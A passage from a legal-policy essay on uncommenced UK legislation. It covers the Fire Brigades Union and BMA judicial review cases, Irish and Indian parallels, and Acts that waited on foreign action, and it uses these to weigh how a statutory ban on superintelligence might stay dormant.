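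The government also held back part of the Electronic Communications Act 2000, a scheme for regulating companies that provided cryptography services, such as those that let people sign documents electronically. It wanted to see whether the industry could regulate itself. Under the Act, the scheme would lapse if it was not brought into force within five years. Gardiner told the Lords in 2013 that self-regulation had worked and the scheme had therefore gone from the statute book. His account does not include how anyone judged that it had worked, but the threat of statutory rules may have encouraged companies to behave.

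Other provisions remain because no one gets round to repealing them. The 1997 command paper said there were no plans to commence part of the Building Act 1984, although the need to do so was under review. Nathan asked whether the public knew that rules passed 13 years earlier might "suddenly spring into life". He also found provisions that later Acts had overtaken, and repeated complaints that departments had found no opportunity for a repeal.

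The Law Commission periodically prepares bills to repeal dormant provisions, so the number that survive is smaller than the number that governments have abandoned over the years.

### Age checks on the internet

Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 is the closest British precedent for a prohibition aimed at technology companies. The Act received Royal Assent on 27 April 2017. Part 3 would have barred commercial pornography websites from serving people in the United Kingdom without checking that they were at least 18. The government appointed the British Board of Film Classification, which gives films their age ratings, as the regulator. The government first aimed to start the checks in April 2018 and later set the date for 15 July 2019.

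A few weeks before that date, ministers admitted that they had failed to notify the European Commission of guidance on the checks, as EU law then required. They announced a delay of about six months. In October 2019, before the six months were up, the Culture Secretary, Nicky Morgan, said that the government would not commence Part 3 and would instead pursue the same aim through a broader law on harmful material online.

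The broader law became the Online Safety Act 2023, which repealed Part 3. Pornography sites had to introduce effective age checks by July 2025, six years after the date ministers had set under the earlier Act. But the new law also covered social media, which Part 3 had left out even though children could find pornography there. Critics had also doubted whether Part 3 protected users' privacy.

Ministers supported the aim of keeping children from accessing pornography throughout, had a regulator in place and had announced when the law would take effect. The administrative mistake caused only a short delay, but it gave them time to decide they preferred a more ambitious law, and the simpler one never took effect.

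### Which causes would apply to a ban on superintelligence?

A ban on developing superintelligence would need far less public money than a care cap. The government would have to pay for a regulator and for specialists to inspect computing centres and examine AI models. Ministers would probably worry more about lost investment and tax revenue, and companies would probably press that point as the start date approached. Identifiable firms would bear the costs early, while the benefit would be the absence of a disaster.

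A change of government would be a serious risk if the ban had to wait for other countries. A Parliament lasts at most five years, and an international agreement could easily take longer. The ministers who had to sign the commencement order might then belong to a party that had voted against the ban, or might have other priorities. Section 40 shows how little a reluctant government needs to do to keep a law from coming into force, especially when a powerful industry also opposes it.

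The ban might also be hard to apply. Parliament would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it, and a definition based on today's methods could miss a system built another way. If ministers discovered the gap after Royal Assent, they would have a respectable reason to wait for a better bill, as they did with the age checks. Regularly revising the technical rules could reduce this problem, but someone would have to keep working on a law that was not yet in force.

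AI companies might offer voluntary limits in place of the ban, much as the cryptography industry regulated itself after 2000. Ministers would find it harder to judge whether the AI limits had worked. People can notice and correct the harm from a fraudulent electronic signature, but a company could appear to be keeping its promise not to build a dangerous system until the system existed.

The overall counts are a poor guide to how likely a ban would be to remain uncommenced. Most of the 69 Acts in the 1997 paper had only one or two uncommenced sections, whereas the ban would be the main point of its Act, which ministers rarely leave uncommenced. But the counts also include many Acts that were fairly easy to commence. Measures such as the care cap and section 40 are a better comparison, because commencing them meant an immediate cost or a dispute with an industry, which ministers could avoid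 by waiting.

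## Can a court make a minister commence an Act?

A court will not order a minister to commence an Act if Parliament has said only that the minister "may" choose the day. But it can stop a minister from permanently giving up that choice, or from using other powers to make the Act unusable before it comes into force. Both rules come from the House of Lords' 1995 judgment on compensation for victims of violent crime. In 2022 the High Court applied that judgment to employment rights that ministers had withheld from the armed forces since 1996.

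### A compensation scheme without an Act

From August 1964 the government compensated people injured by violent crime through a scheme that ministers had created under the prerogative rather than by an Act. Parliament voted the money each year. The payments were ex gratia, meaning the government made them voluntarily and victims could not sue for them. A board of senior lawyers assessed each case and awarded roughly what a civil court would have made the attacker pay, including lost earnings up to a limit.

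In 1978 a Royal Commission recommended putting the scheme on a statutory basis, and Parliament legislated for this in the Criminal Justice Act 1988. Sections 108 to 117 kept the individual assessments but gave victims a legal right to payment. They would start on a day the Home Secretary "may" appoint. The same clause covered most of the Act, and over the next few years ministers commenced nearly everything else under it. They held back the compensation sections at first because the board, which had a heavy backlog, asked them to.

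Meanwhile, the old scheme was becoming much more expensive. In November 1992 the Home Secretary, Kenneth Clarke, announced a cheaper replacement, and his successor, Michael Howard, published the details in a white paper in December 1993. Victims would receive a fixed sum from a tariff of injuries, with nothing extra for lost earnings. Officials expected this to halve the annual cost by 2000–01. The white paper stated that the 1988 sections "will not now be implemented" and would be repealed when a suitable opportunity arose. The tariff scheme began on 1 April 1994, again under the prerogative.

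The government had an almost immediate opportunity to repeal the sections through a criminal justice bill that was before Parliament in 1994 but, as Leigh points out, did not use it. Parliament also defeated an amendment to that bill that would have forced ministers to commence the sections. They were therefore still on the statute book, but not in force, when the case came to court.

The claimants were eleven trade unions and similar bodies, including the Fire Brigades Union, whose members risked being attacked at work. They applied for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a minister or public body has acted lawfully. They asked the court to declare that Howard had acted unlawfully by failing to commence the 1988 scheme and by introducing the tariff. They also asked for an order of mandamus, now called a mandatory order, compelling him to bring the 1988 scheme into force.

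### No duty to appoint a day

The first court to hear the case refused all of these requests. The unions then won in the Court of Appeal on the tariff but not on commencement, and each side appealed to the House of Lords on the point it had lost. The Lords' judgments in *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (1995), usually known as the Fire Brigades Union case, are still the main authority on commencement powers.

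The unions' barrister argued that Howard could choose when to start the scheme but not whether to start it. None of the five judges was willing to order him to start it. Lord Mustill gave the plainest reason, which was that the Act used "may" for a choice and "shall" for an order, and the commencement clause used both words within a few lines of each other. If Parliament had wanted to compel the Home Secretary to act as soon as practicable, it could easily have said so.

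A duty to commence could also have absurd results. Lord Browne-Wilkinson pointed out that the same clause governed new rules on extradition. If Britain had later signed a treaty that made those rules unsuitable, the duty would have required the minister to bring them in anyway. Lord Mustill added that a scheme might turn out to have administrative flaws, or the country might no longer be able to afford it.

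The judges were also worried about their own role. An order of mandamus would have required the minister to bring an Act of Parliament into effect, and he could have been imprisoned for disobeying it. Browne-Wilkinson thought this came "dangerously close" to making legislation, which is Parliament's job. Mustill also raised a practical difficulty. A court can review a decision once, on the facts at the time it was made, but a minister who has not appointed a day is failing to do so every day, so claimants could return to court each time circumstances changed.

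Two judges came closer to the unions' position. Lord Lloyd read the clause as a power "to say when, but not whether", although he found it unnecessary to decide whether it imposed a duty to commence. In the Court of Appeal, Sir Thomas Bingham, the senior civil judge, had held that the Home Secretary had a legal duty to commence the scheme as soon as he properly judged it appropriate. But Bingham allowed the Home Secretary to consider the time needed for preparation, the board's request for delay and the rising cost, and concluded that the Home Secretary had not broken the duty.

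Bingham's approach would have given the unions nothing more, but it might have helped later claimants. Under a qualified duty to commence, a minister needs a good reason for delay and a court can ask whether the reason is good enough, while the Lords' approach requires much less of the minister.

The Lords left open the possibility that some Acts could impose a binding duty to commence them. Lord Browne-Wilkinson observed that Parliament sets a time limit when it wants to impose such a duty, citing section 5(2) of the Domestic Violence and Matrimonial Proceedings Act 1976. Lord Nicholls said that a court would need clearer language than the 1988 Act contained, or "a compelling context", to find one.

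### The duty to keep the question open

Browne-Wilkinson did not accept that having no duty to commence the scheme left Howard free to abandon it. That would mean, he said, that both Houses had passed a bill through all its stages, and the Queen had assented to it, merely to let a minister decide at will whether it should become law. He thought this constitutionally dangerous and contrary to common sense. Parliament had given the minister the power so that he could bring the sections into force when the time was right.

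He inferred from this purpose that the Home Secretary had to consider from time to time whether to bring the sections into force, and could not surrender the power, either for himself or for his successors. Nicholls added that deciding not to commence a provision does not end the duty to keep considering it. That duty passes to each new holder of the office and lasts until someone commences the provision or Parliament repeals it.

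The five judges broadly accepted that the minister had to keep commencement under review, as the government conceded. The judges split three to two over whether Howard had broken that duty and whether a court could intervene. Browne-Wilkinson, Lloyd and Nicholls ruled against him, though their reasons were not identical.

Lloyd concentrated on the white paper, in which Howard had said that he would not implement the scheme. Lloyd said that ministers "must be taken at their word". The government argued that Howard had given nothing up, because he or a later Home Secretary could always change course, but Lloyd called this "little short of fanciful".

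Browne-Wilkinson agreed that the announcement was unlawful. The new scheme would make the old one more expensive or impossible to restore, and he added that Howard could not create this obstacle to commencement and then cite it as his reason for not going ahead.

Nicholls thought the announcement alone would not have justified a remedy. Howard had misunderstood his duty, but if the court had told him to think again, he would certainly have reached the same answer because of the cost. Nicholls thought the tariff scheme did justify a remedy, because it involved replacing the old board with a new authority and the government meant it to be permanent. He concluded that once it was running, the Home Secretary would have no realistic chance of keeping the 1988 scheme under review. The Home Secretary could have postponed the 1988 scheme because of its cost, but he needed Parliament to repeal it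 before he could put something incompatible in its place.

### What a dormant Act does to the prerogative

The prerogative was central to the case because it allowed Howard to pay compensation without an Act. Under a rule the Lords set in *De Keyser's Royal Hotel* in 1920, a minister can no longer use a prerogative power once an Act governs the same matter. The unions needed to show that an Act could limit the prerogative in a similar way before it came into force.

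The Lords held that the 1920 rule did not apply, because a provision that is not in force has not yet replaced anything. The prerogative power to compensate victims had therefore survived the 1988 Act. But the commencement clause had been in force since Royal Assent, and the majority held that Howard could not use the prerogative in a way that defeated it.

Browne-Wilkinson explained this by imagining that Parliament had set the 1988 scheme to start one year after Royal Assent. During that year the Home Secretary could have kept paying victims under the old scheme. But it would plainly have been improper for him to close the old board and build a different system, knowing that he would have to undo the work on the anniversary. Browne-Wilkinson thought the same applied when a minister, rather than the Act, chose the date.

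The argument is persuasive up to a point. In the imaginary case, the minister knows that the statutory scheme will start because Parliament has fixed the date, whereas the real minister did not know this and had sound financial reasons for thinking that it should not start. Mustill instead treated the period before commencement as one in which Parliament had not yet taken control of the subject. Even so, the majority's view has been influential. The Supreme Court cited it as an example of a limit on the prerogative in the 2017 case about whether ministers could begin Britain's withdrawal from the European Union without an Act.

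### The two dissents

Lord Keith thought the courts should not intervene at all, because the timing of commencement was a political and administrative decision that could properly be challenged only in Parliament. Howard had to keep the matter under review, but in Keith's opinion he owed that duty to Parliament, not to the public. Keith held that victims had no right to the 1988 scheme, even if they had hoped for it. He also did not regard the tariff as final, since a later government with different politics could dismantle it.

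Mustill called the unions' argument about the continuing duty "altogether more formidable" than their others, but he did not accept that Howard had broken the duty. According to the summary of his speech in The Independent's *Injury tariff scheme ruled unlawful* (1995), he reasoned that merely introducing a cheaper scheme could not in itself be an abuse of a prerogative that still existed. If the white paper had shown disrespect for Parliament, that was for Parliament to deal with. He acknowledged that the courts had stepped in over the previous 30 years because Parliament's own checks on ministers sometimes fell short, and he thought this had benefited the public. But he feared that going further would cross the boundary between courts and Parliament that the Bill of Rights had set three centuries earlier.

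Events in 1994 give some support to each side. Parliament had voted down an amendment that would have forced commencement, so it is hard to claim that Howard was defying the wishes of the House of Commons at the time. But a government with a majority can usually defeat such an amendment, which makes Parliament a weak check on the ministers who control its votes. Parliament had also not repealed the scheme, and only repeal could have released Howard from the duty.

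### Was the ruling too narrow?

Leigh believed the Lords had reached the right result for the wrong reasons. He thought the decision depended on a careless sentence in a white paper, and that Howard would have won if he had called the tariff an interim measure. No senior official would let a minister repeat the mistake, so the ruling might make ministers more guarded in what they say without giving Parliament any more control.

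This criticism probably understates how far the majority relied on what Howard did. Nicholls said expressly that the case went beyond statements of intention, because abolishing the board would make the 1988 scheme very difficult to start. Calling the new arrangements temporary would not have met that objection if the government was plainly building them to last. But Leigh was right that a minister who does nothing and chooses his words carefully faces little legal risk.

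He also questioned whether renouncing a power really differed from never using it. No minister had formally abandoned the Easter Act, for example, yet in 1995 he found it hard to believe that anyone in Whitehall was actively reviewing it. He argued that if courts took the duty to review seriously, they would eventually have to decide how much delay was reasonable.

Leigh would have preferred one of two bolder rulings. The Lords could have extended the 1920 rule to Acts not yet in force, so that a government that changed its mind would have to go back to Parliament. Or they could have ordered the minister to commence the scheme but suspended the order long enough for him to ask Parliament to repeal the scheme. If Parliament refused, the court could hardly be accused of overriding its wishes. The suspended order is attractive because it would put the burden of winning a vote on the government.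 But it would also make every dormant provision a possible lawsuit, and some of them, like the care cap, would cost a great deal.

### What Parliament did next

The unions' victory did not bring the 1988 scheme into force. The government withdrew its tariff and introduced new legislation, which Parliament passed that November, seven months after the judgment, as the Criminal Injuries Compensation Act 1995. The Act repealed the dormant sections and authorised a new tariff scheme, which began in April 1996. This scheme was more generous than Howard's first version and included some compensation for long-term loss of earnings.

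Ministers therefore got most of what they had wanted, but they had to put a bill through both Houses and made concessions along the way. For a claimant, the most valuable result of a successful case may be that the government has to argue for its change of policy in public, although a government with a secure majority will normally win the vote.

### Employment rights for the armed forces

The 2022 case tested what happens when a minister avoids Howard's mistakes. Employees in Britain gained the right to claim for unfair dismissal in 1971, but Parliament left out the armed forces. In 1993 it passed a provision that would have let ministers extend the right to them, but ministers did not commence it. Section 192 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 contains a similar provision. Until a minister appoints a day for the full version of that section, a temporary version keeps service personnel from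 bringing unfair dismissal claims in an employment tribunal. They can already bring claims there for discrimination and equal pay.

Dr Glynn Evans left the Army Reserve in July 2019 and wanted to claim unfair dismissal. He and the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, started judicial review proceedings in January 2020, claiming that the Defence Secretary had failed to consider commencing section 192. The Ministry of Defence replied that it was reviewing its internal complaints system and would consider the section in that review. A judge stopped the case in July 2020 because the promised review had made it pointless, but she ordered the ministry to pay the claimants' costs because it had not offered the review when they first wrote to it.

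The claimants received the ministry's eventual decision in January 2021. It appears to have been drafted with close attention to the Fire Brigades Union case. Ministers would not commence section 192 "at this time", because they wanted to improve the complaints system first. They would not seek to repeal the section either, since they might want it in future. The decision was not permanent, and ministers would carry out a more substantial review once the reforms had settled in.

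The claimants went back to court, and the BMA carried on alone after Evans withdrew. It argued that the minister had only partly considered the question and had put off the real work. It also said that officials had misled him about the history of the complaints system, that he had relied on irrelevant points and ignored relevant ones, and that he had not found out enough about costs. Its barrister stressed that no Defence Secretary had properly considered the power in 24 years.

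In *The British Medical Association v Secretary of State for Defence* (2022), Mr Justice Bourne took two binding rules from the 1995 speeches. A clause of this kind creates no court-enforceable duty to appoint a day, but it creates a duty to consider from time to time whether to appoint one. The speeches were less helpful on whether a court could review a decision merely to wait. Bourne doubted that a majority of the Lords would have let a court examine whether such a decision was rational, but he thought they would have allowed a challenge on a fundamental ground such as bad faith. The government's barrister did not argue that the decision was beyond review.

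He therefore reviewed it, but with a "light touch". The Act said the minister "may" appoint a day, there were many possible reasons for waiting, and the choice involved policy questions about which rights to extend and how they would fit with the complaints system. A minister acting in good faith could decide which factors mattered and how much. The court would intervene only if the decision was irrational in the legal sense, meaning no reasonable minister could have made it.

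The BMA lost on every point. Bourne found no requirement that consideration be "full", so the minister could lawfully decide to wait for the reforms and look again later. Some of the officials' advice was unconvincing and some was wrong. For example, officials said that section 192 would let service personnel claim for unlawful deductions from wages, which the Act does not allow. But these errors did not affect the basic reason for waiting, which was that the two complaints systems were connected and ministers were about to change one.

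Bourne also rejected the BMA's argument that a minister must point to a change of circumstances before holding a provision back. This is hard to reconcile with Browne-Wilkinson's speech, which described the power as one to be used when appropriate unless a later change made that undesirable. Bourne could distinguish the 1988 Act, because section 192 left ministers to decide which employment rights to extend as well as when. In an ordinary case, where Parliament has settled the content of the law and left only the date open, a claimant could still try to rely on Browne-Wilkinson's description of the power.

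The barrister Jonathan Lewis, in *The justiciability of legislative commencement decisions* (2022), thought the judgment made clear that courts can review commencement decisions, but warned that claimants would face "an uphill struggle". The warning seems more important, because in practice the duty to review only required the Defence Secretary to receive a paper, give a sensible reason for delay and leave the question open.

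### Ireland and India

Courts in two other countries have faced the same question, and the government won in both, although their written constitutions might have given the courts more confidence to intervene.

In the Irish case, Christopher Sheehan was injured in a fall on a footpath in Cork in 1983 and sued the city's corporation. Irish law made a road authority liable for repairing a path badly but not for failing to repair it at all. Section 60 of the Civil Liability Act 1961 would have removed this distinction, but the government had to set a start date "not earlier than" 1 April 1967, and no government had done so. In 1984, a member of the Irish parliament asked why, and the Minister for the Environment replied that the road network was not yet good enough to justify the extra obligation on road authorities (Oireachtas, *Written Answers*, 1984).

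Sheehan won at first in the High Court. In *State (Sheehan) v The Government of Ireland*, Costello (1986) held that the government had a duty to commence section 60 within a reasonable time after April 1967, and that 19 years was too long. The court ordered the government to commence it within six months. The order could not have helped Sheehan, because section 60 would apply only to injuries suffered after it came into force. The House of Lords later refused to make the same kind of order against Howard.

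The Supreme Court took the opposite view the next year in *State (Sheehan) v The Government of Ireland*. The result in the judgments of Finlay and Henchy (1987) depended on the wording, as it later did in London. Henchy concluded that the section merely enabled the government to act, because it provided that a day "may" be fixed and lacked a phrase such as "as soon as may be", which Parliament had used elsewhere. But he added that if the section had required commencement, the government could not constitutionally have repealed it in practice by doing nothing. Chief Justice Finlay left open whether an Irish court could order a government to commence a law, since neither side had argued the point. In June 2026, almost 65 years after the Act was passed, the Irish Statute Book's *Civil Liability Act 1961* (2026) still listed section 60 as not commenced.

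The Forty-fourth Amendment to India's constitution received the President's assent in April 1979. The government commenced all of it except section 3, which changed the safeguards for people detained without trial. A. K. Roy, a Marxist member of parliament detained under a 1980 security ordinance, asked the Supreme Court to order the government to commence section 3.

In December 1981, the judges in *A. K. Roy, Etc vs Union Of India And Anr* refused by three to two to make the government bring a constitutional amendment into force. Chief Justice Chandrachud accepted that Parliament could not have meant to give the government a veto over the amendment. But he reasoned that Parliament had left the date to the government's judgment and could censure ministers who betrayed its trust. The two dissenting judges thought the government had to act within a reasonable time. They could not believe that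 any practical difficulty remained after two and a half years, and they did not think Parliament's power to censure ministers relieved the court of its responsibility.

The majority's position is uncomfortable, because it told the government that it had no right to veto the section but gave Roy no means of preventing a veto. The India Forum's *Improving Preventive Detention Laws* (2023) reported that the section was still not in force 44 years after the amendment. Chandrachud suggested that a court could have compelled commencement if Parliament had laid down an "objective standard" to control the government's discretion. That is close to Browne-Wilkinson's point about time limits, and Henchy's remark about "as soon as may be" also suggests that firmer wording might have changed the result in Ireland.

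### What a claimant can win

Under an ordinary British clause saying that a minister "may" appoint a day, a claimant can ask a court to make the minister consider whether to appoint one. Bringing a case may be enough, as in 2020, when the claimants obtained a review and their costs without a full hearing. A claimant can also obtain a ruling that a minister has unlawfully renounced the power, or has used the prerogative to set up an arrangement that leaves the Act no realistic prospect of coming into force. A claimant can also challenge a decision made in bad faith or one that no reasonable minister could have made. The minister still chooses the date, and can lawfully refuse to name one because of cost, administrative problems or a change of policy.

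In April 2026 the government said it was keeping commencement of the Easter Act under review, which would probably satisfy this test. In 2018 and 2019 ministers announced that they would not commence section 40, on press regulation, or the age checks for pornography sites. Those announcements look more open to challenge because they resemble the sentence in Howard's white paper. But a successful claimant might have gained little, since ministers could have reconsidered and refused again for the same reasons, without saying they would never commence the provisions.

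Suppose Parliament passed a ban on superintelligence that a minister "may" commence once other countries had adopted the same rule, and those countries then adopted it. Campaigners could insist that the minister consider commencing the ban. If the minister replied that it would reduce investment too much, or that officials needed another year to prepare, a court that reviewed the decision as lightly as in Bourne would probably accept the answer. The campaigners' case would be stronger if the government had used non-statutory powers to set up a permanent national programme to build superintelligence while the ban remained unrepealed, because that would resemble Howard's tariff. Even then, the government could ask Parliament to repeal the ban.

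A clause saying that the minister "must" commence the ban within a fixed time of a clearly defined event would give campaigners a much stronger case. Browne-Wilkinson and Nicholls both accepted that a court might enforce a duty imposed in clear words, although neither had to decide whether it would make a mandatory order. The minister would then most likely argue that the event had not happened, and judges might be reluctant to contradict a minister about what foreign governments had done.

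## Which British Acts have waited for other countries to act?

Ministers have held back several British Acts while waiting for other countries to act. Limits on Arctic sealing took effect after about 17 months, and controls on private warship building after about 15. A 1998 ban on nuclear explosions and a 2013 scheme for dealing with Antarctic accidents are still not in force. Provisions for a European Community patent never took effect, and Parliament repealed them after 27 years.

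The commencement clauses in most of these Acts give ministers an ordinary power to choose the day and do not mention other countries. Ministers chose to wait for a treaty. Only the sealing Act and a 1933 Act on foreign court judgments made another country's conduct a legal condition.

### A close season for seals

In the 1870s, ships from several countries hunted seals around Jan Mayen, an Arctic island east of Greenland. This hunting risked exterminating the seals, according to a Swedish ordinance of 1876 in the University of Oregon's *Treaty concerning the Jan Mayen Seal Fishery*, a collection of the countries' laws. A close season, when hunting is banned, would give the seals some protection. But if it applied only to British captains, their foreign competitors could keep hunting.

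Section 1 of the *Seal Fishery Act 1875* allowed the government to apply the Act by Order in Council once it appeared that the foreign states involved in the fishery "have made or will make" similar rules for their own ships and subjects. The Act did not name those states or require a treaty. Ministers judged whether the other states had done enough, and could attach conditions to the order or withdraw it. They had to lay the order before both Houses, but neither House had to approve it.

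The Act received Royal Assent on 14 June 1875, and the government made the order on 28 November 1876. By then Norway had passed a law and banned its ships from sealing before 3 April each year. Sweden did the same two days after the British order. Germany and the Netherlands passed laws in December 1876 and issued the detailed rules early in 1877. Russia did not legislate until December 1878.

The words "will make" were therefore essential, because if Parliament had written only "have made", Britain would have had to wait two more years for Russia, and the other countries might have waited for Britain. Sweden's ordinance also relied on promises, referring to governments that had already issued rules or had "declared their willingness" to do so.

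Each country punished its own sealers. Norway and Sweden set fines of 200 to 10,000 kronor and gave half the money to the informer. The Swedish ordinance stated that the penalty had to outweigh the profit from breaking the rule. It is less clear how many captains obeyed or whether the seals recovered. Parliament was still amending the British Act in 1993 and has since repealed it.

Relying on Russia's promise was a modest risk. If Russia had broken it, British sealers would have lost part of a season's catch, and ministers could have withdrawn the order. A country that relied on a false promise about superintelligence might not be able to correct its mistake.

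### Foreign judgments, one country at a time

The Foreign Judgments (Reciprocal Enforcement) Act 1933 lets someone who has won a case abroad enforce the judgment through the British courts without suing again. Parliament wanted other countries to do the same for British judgments, so ministers may apply the Act to a country only if they are satisfied that "substantial reciprocity of treatment will be assured". This test appears in an order of May 1936 in The London Gazette (1936). Another order, also in The London Gazette, extended the Act to Belgium from 26 November 1936, more than three and a half years after Royal Assent.

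Ministers apply the *Foreign Judgments (Reciprocal Enforcement) Act 1933* to one country at a time, so a country that refuses to cooperate cannot delay the Act's application to others. Section 9 also gives countries a reason to cooperate, because ministers can make a country's judgments unenforceable in the United Kingdom if its courts treat British judgments much less favourably than British courts treat theirs.

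A reciprocity test does not guarantee reciprocity, however. An older law, the Administration of Justice Act 1920, also requires reciprocity before ministers make an order for registering judgments from other parts of what was then the Empire. *The registration of English judgments in the Cayman Islands* (2023), a paper from the barristers' chambers Crown Office Chambers, reports that English courts can register Cayman judgments under a 1985 order, but that the widely held view is that Cayman courts cannot register English ones. The paper says this "ought to be impossible" under the Act. If that view is right, ministers have treated the condition as met for decades when it was not.

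The 1933 Act is a weaker precedent than the sealing Act for a ban on superintelligence. It offers foreign litigants a benefit, which Britain can give to Belgians and withhold from others. A ban would restrict people in Britain, so the government could not bring it into force for one foreign country at a time.

### Private warships and the Washington treaty

The Treaties of Washington Act 1922 was part of an attempt to stop an arms race. The British Empire, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty on 6 February 1922 limiting the number and size of their largest warships. Each government could restrain its own navy without legislation, but the minister introducing the bill told the Commons that he had no power to prevent a private firm from building ships of any size (Hansard, 1922).

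The bill barred anyone from building a warship without a licence from the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy. Under the clause printed in Hansard, the Admiralty could refuse a licence only if the treaty required it. Its staff could inspect shipyards. Offenders risked a fine of up to £100, two years in prison and the loss of the ship, by far the most serious penalty for a shipbuilder.

The commencement clause, printed in Hansard, let the government choose the start date by Order in Council and did not mention the treaty or the other powers. Ministers nevertheless waited for the treaty, which could take effect only when all the signatories had deposited their ratifications, as a Foreign Office minister explained in July 1923 (Hansard). That happened on 17 August 1923, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1922).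 In October the government ordered the Act to start on the 15th of that month (The London Gazette (1923)).

The later start date affected only private shipyards, because the government was already applying the limits to its own navy. Lord Lee of Fareham, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, told the Lords in June 1922 that Britain was doing so "without waiting for ratification by other signatory Powers" (Hansard). Some people had advised him to delay, but he thought the agreements would break down without mutual trust and that the greatest naval power should set an example.

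Japan was more cautious. According to the Evening Star's *Washington Treaties* (1922), it planned to begin scrapping warships once it had exchanged ratifications with Britain and the United States, whatever France and Italy did. This would have let the three largest navies go ahead without the two slower signatories. In July 1923 an MP asked whether Japan had formally proposed this, and the Prime Minister, Stanley Baldwin, said it had not.

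Captain Elliot, a backbencher, objected that an agreement among a few leading powers would not bind other countries. Spain had not signed the treaty, so German engineers could set up dockyards there and build ships larger than the treaty allowed for a South American country. He did not expect this to happen soon. The treaty eventually lapsed at the end of 1936 because Japan, which had signed it, gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving.

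### A fixed date that ministers kept moving

The Merchant Shipping (Convention) Act 1914 was meant to carry out an international convention on safety at sea, which governments had agreed in January that year, after the sinking of the *Titanic*. The Act was due to start on 1 July 1915, but ministers could postpone it by Order in Council for up to a year at a time.

They used that power repeatedly. By the spring of 1923 the start date had moved to 1 July that year, and on 31 May the government postponed it again, to 1 January 1924. The only reason given in the order, printed in The London Gazette, is that the King "deems it expedient". Governments agreed a new safety convention in 1929.

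The First World War began days before the Act received Royal Assent and easily explains the early postponements, but not those of 1922 and 1923. Ministers could leave the Easter Act dormant by doing nothing, but keeping the 1914 Act out of force required a new order at least once a year, which evidently did not deter them.

### Antarctic accidents

Part 1 of the Antarctic Act 2013 has been waiting for a much larger group of countries to act. In 2005 the countries that make decisions under the Antarctic Treaty adopted an annex on liability for environmental emergencies. It requires those who run research stations, expeditions and tours in Antarctica to guard against accidents and respond promptly if one happens. If an operator fails to respond and a country does so instead, the operator must repay the cost.

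In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Draft Antarctic Bill* (2009), the government explained that the liability rules would not start until the annex was in force, "in order to provide a level playing field for British Antarctic operators". Only four countries had ratified the annex at that point. In the same document, the government said it hoped British regulation would be a model for other countries, but the rules would be a poor model until they started.

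The bill eventually reached Parliament as a private member's bill, according to UK Parliament's *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013). Section 18(3) of the Act leaves the start of Part 1 to the Secretary of State, who "may by order" appoint a day, and does not mention the annex. Only the explanatory notes give the government's plan, which is to make the order when the annex takes effect. For that to happen, all 28 countries that adopted the annex must approve it. Legally, a minister could start Part 1 now, or not start it even after every country had approved.

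Britain approved the annex on 18 April 2013, less than a month after the Act received Royal Assent, and was the seventh country to do so. Ferrada and Caldera's *Negotiation, adoption and domestic implementation of the annex on liability* puts the number of approvals at 19 by May 2024. The most recent of these was France's, in November 2021. In September 2025 the Daily Maverick (2025) listed the nine countries yet to approve it as Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Bulgaria, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Türkiye approved the annex the next month, according to *Annex VI to the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty register, but it was not one of the original 28 countries, so its approval does not count towards the total.

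Ferrada and Caldera suggest that countries have delayed approving the annex because they consider it inadequate, worry about the cost of responding to accidents, or give Antarctica a low priority. Because every approval is necessary, a country that does not oppose the annex can still block it by neglecting to approve it.

Some countries have not waited. Ferrada and Caldera found that six of the countries that had approved the annex, including Sweden, Norway, Finland and Russia, already had national rules in force. Sweden's started in October 2006. Australia, New Zealand and Germany have passed laws but suspended them, as Britain has. India brought in its own legislation without having approved the annex. The annex does not prevent a country from acting early, so Britain's wait is a choice about competition between operators.

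### A patent for the whole Community

Sections 86 and 87 of the Patents Act 1977 were written for the Community Patent Convention, which the nine members of the European Economic Community had signed in 1975 to create a single patent covering all nine countries. All nine had to ratify the convention, and it never came into force (patent examiners' manual, *Section 86*). Parliament removed the unused sections from the *Patents Act 1977* on 1 January 2005.

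Parliament wrote other parts of the same Act for a separate treaty, the European Patent Convention, and these took effect in June 1978. Under that convention an inventor makes one application and receives a bundle of national patents. Article 169 required ratification by only six countries, provided that they handled enough patent applications between them, and the convention came into force in October 1977.

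The lower threshold clearly helped, because the countries that were ready could start without the others. But the Community patent was also more ambitious, because it required countries to accept a single right across all their territories. It might have run into difficulty even if six ratifications had been enough.

### A nuclear ban that Parliament passed twice

The *Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998* would make it an offence to knowingly cause a nuclear explosion, except in an armed conflict, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The offence would cover British citizens and companies anywhere in the world. The Act would also give international inspectors the right to enter sites in the United Kingdom.

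Parliament passed the Act to carry out the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Article XIV of the treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors when negotiators drew up the list. By the end of 2023, after Russia had withdrawn its ratification, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of the United States and China. The treaty was still not in force in March 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The article nevertheless credits the treaty with establishing a norm against testing. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature, and none of them had signed it.

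Section 15(1) of the *Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998* brings the Act into force "on such day as the Secretary of State may appoint" and does not mention the treaty. The official text as it stood in April 2003 still contained provisions marked "prospective", meaning that they had not started, and no minister appears to have commenced the Act since. The clause also lacks the usual words allowing different days for different purposes, so a minister who wanted only the ban would apparently have had to start the inspection rules as well, although they would have had little effect without the treaty.

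Though not in force, the Act helped the government ratify the treaty. It received Royal Assent on 18 March 1998, and on 6 April the United Kingdom and France became the first countries with nuclear weapons to ratify. With legislation ready, Britain could promise that it would be able to meet its obligations when they began. But people can mistake such a law for one in force. *Chapter 2 Nuclear Tests* (2015), a guide to good practice for parliaments, says the Act "makes it a crime to cause a nuclear explosion".

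By 2015 that was true only because of another Act, the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which Parliament passed after the terrorist attacks of 11 September. Section 47 made it an offence to cause a nuclear weapon explosion, or to develop, make or possess a nuclear weapon, again with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It came into force in December 2001, without waiting for any other country.

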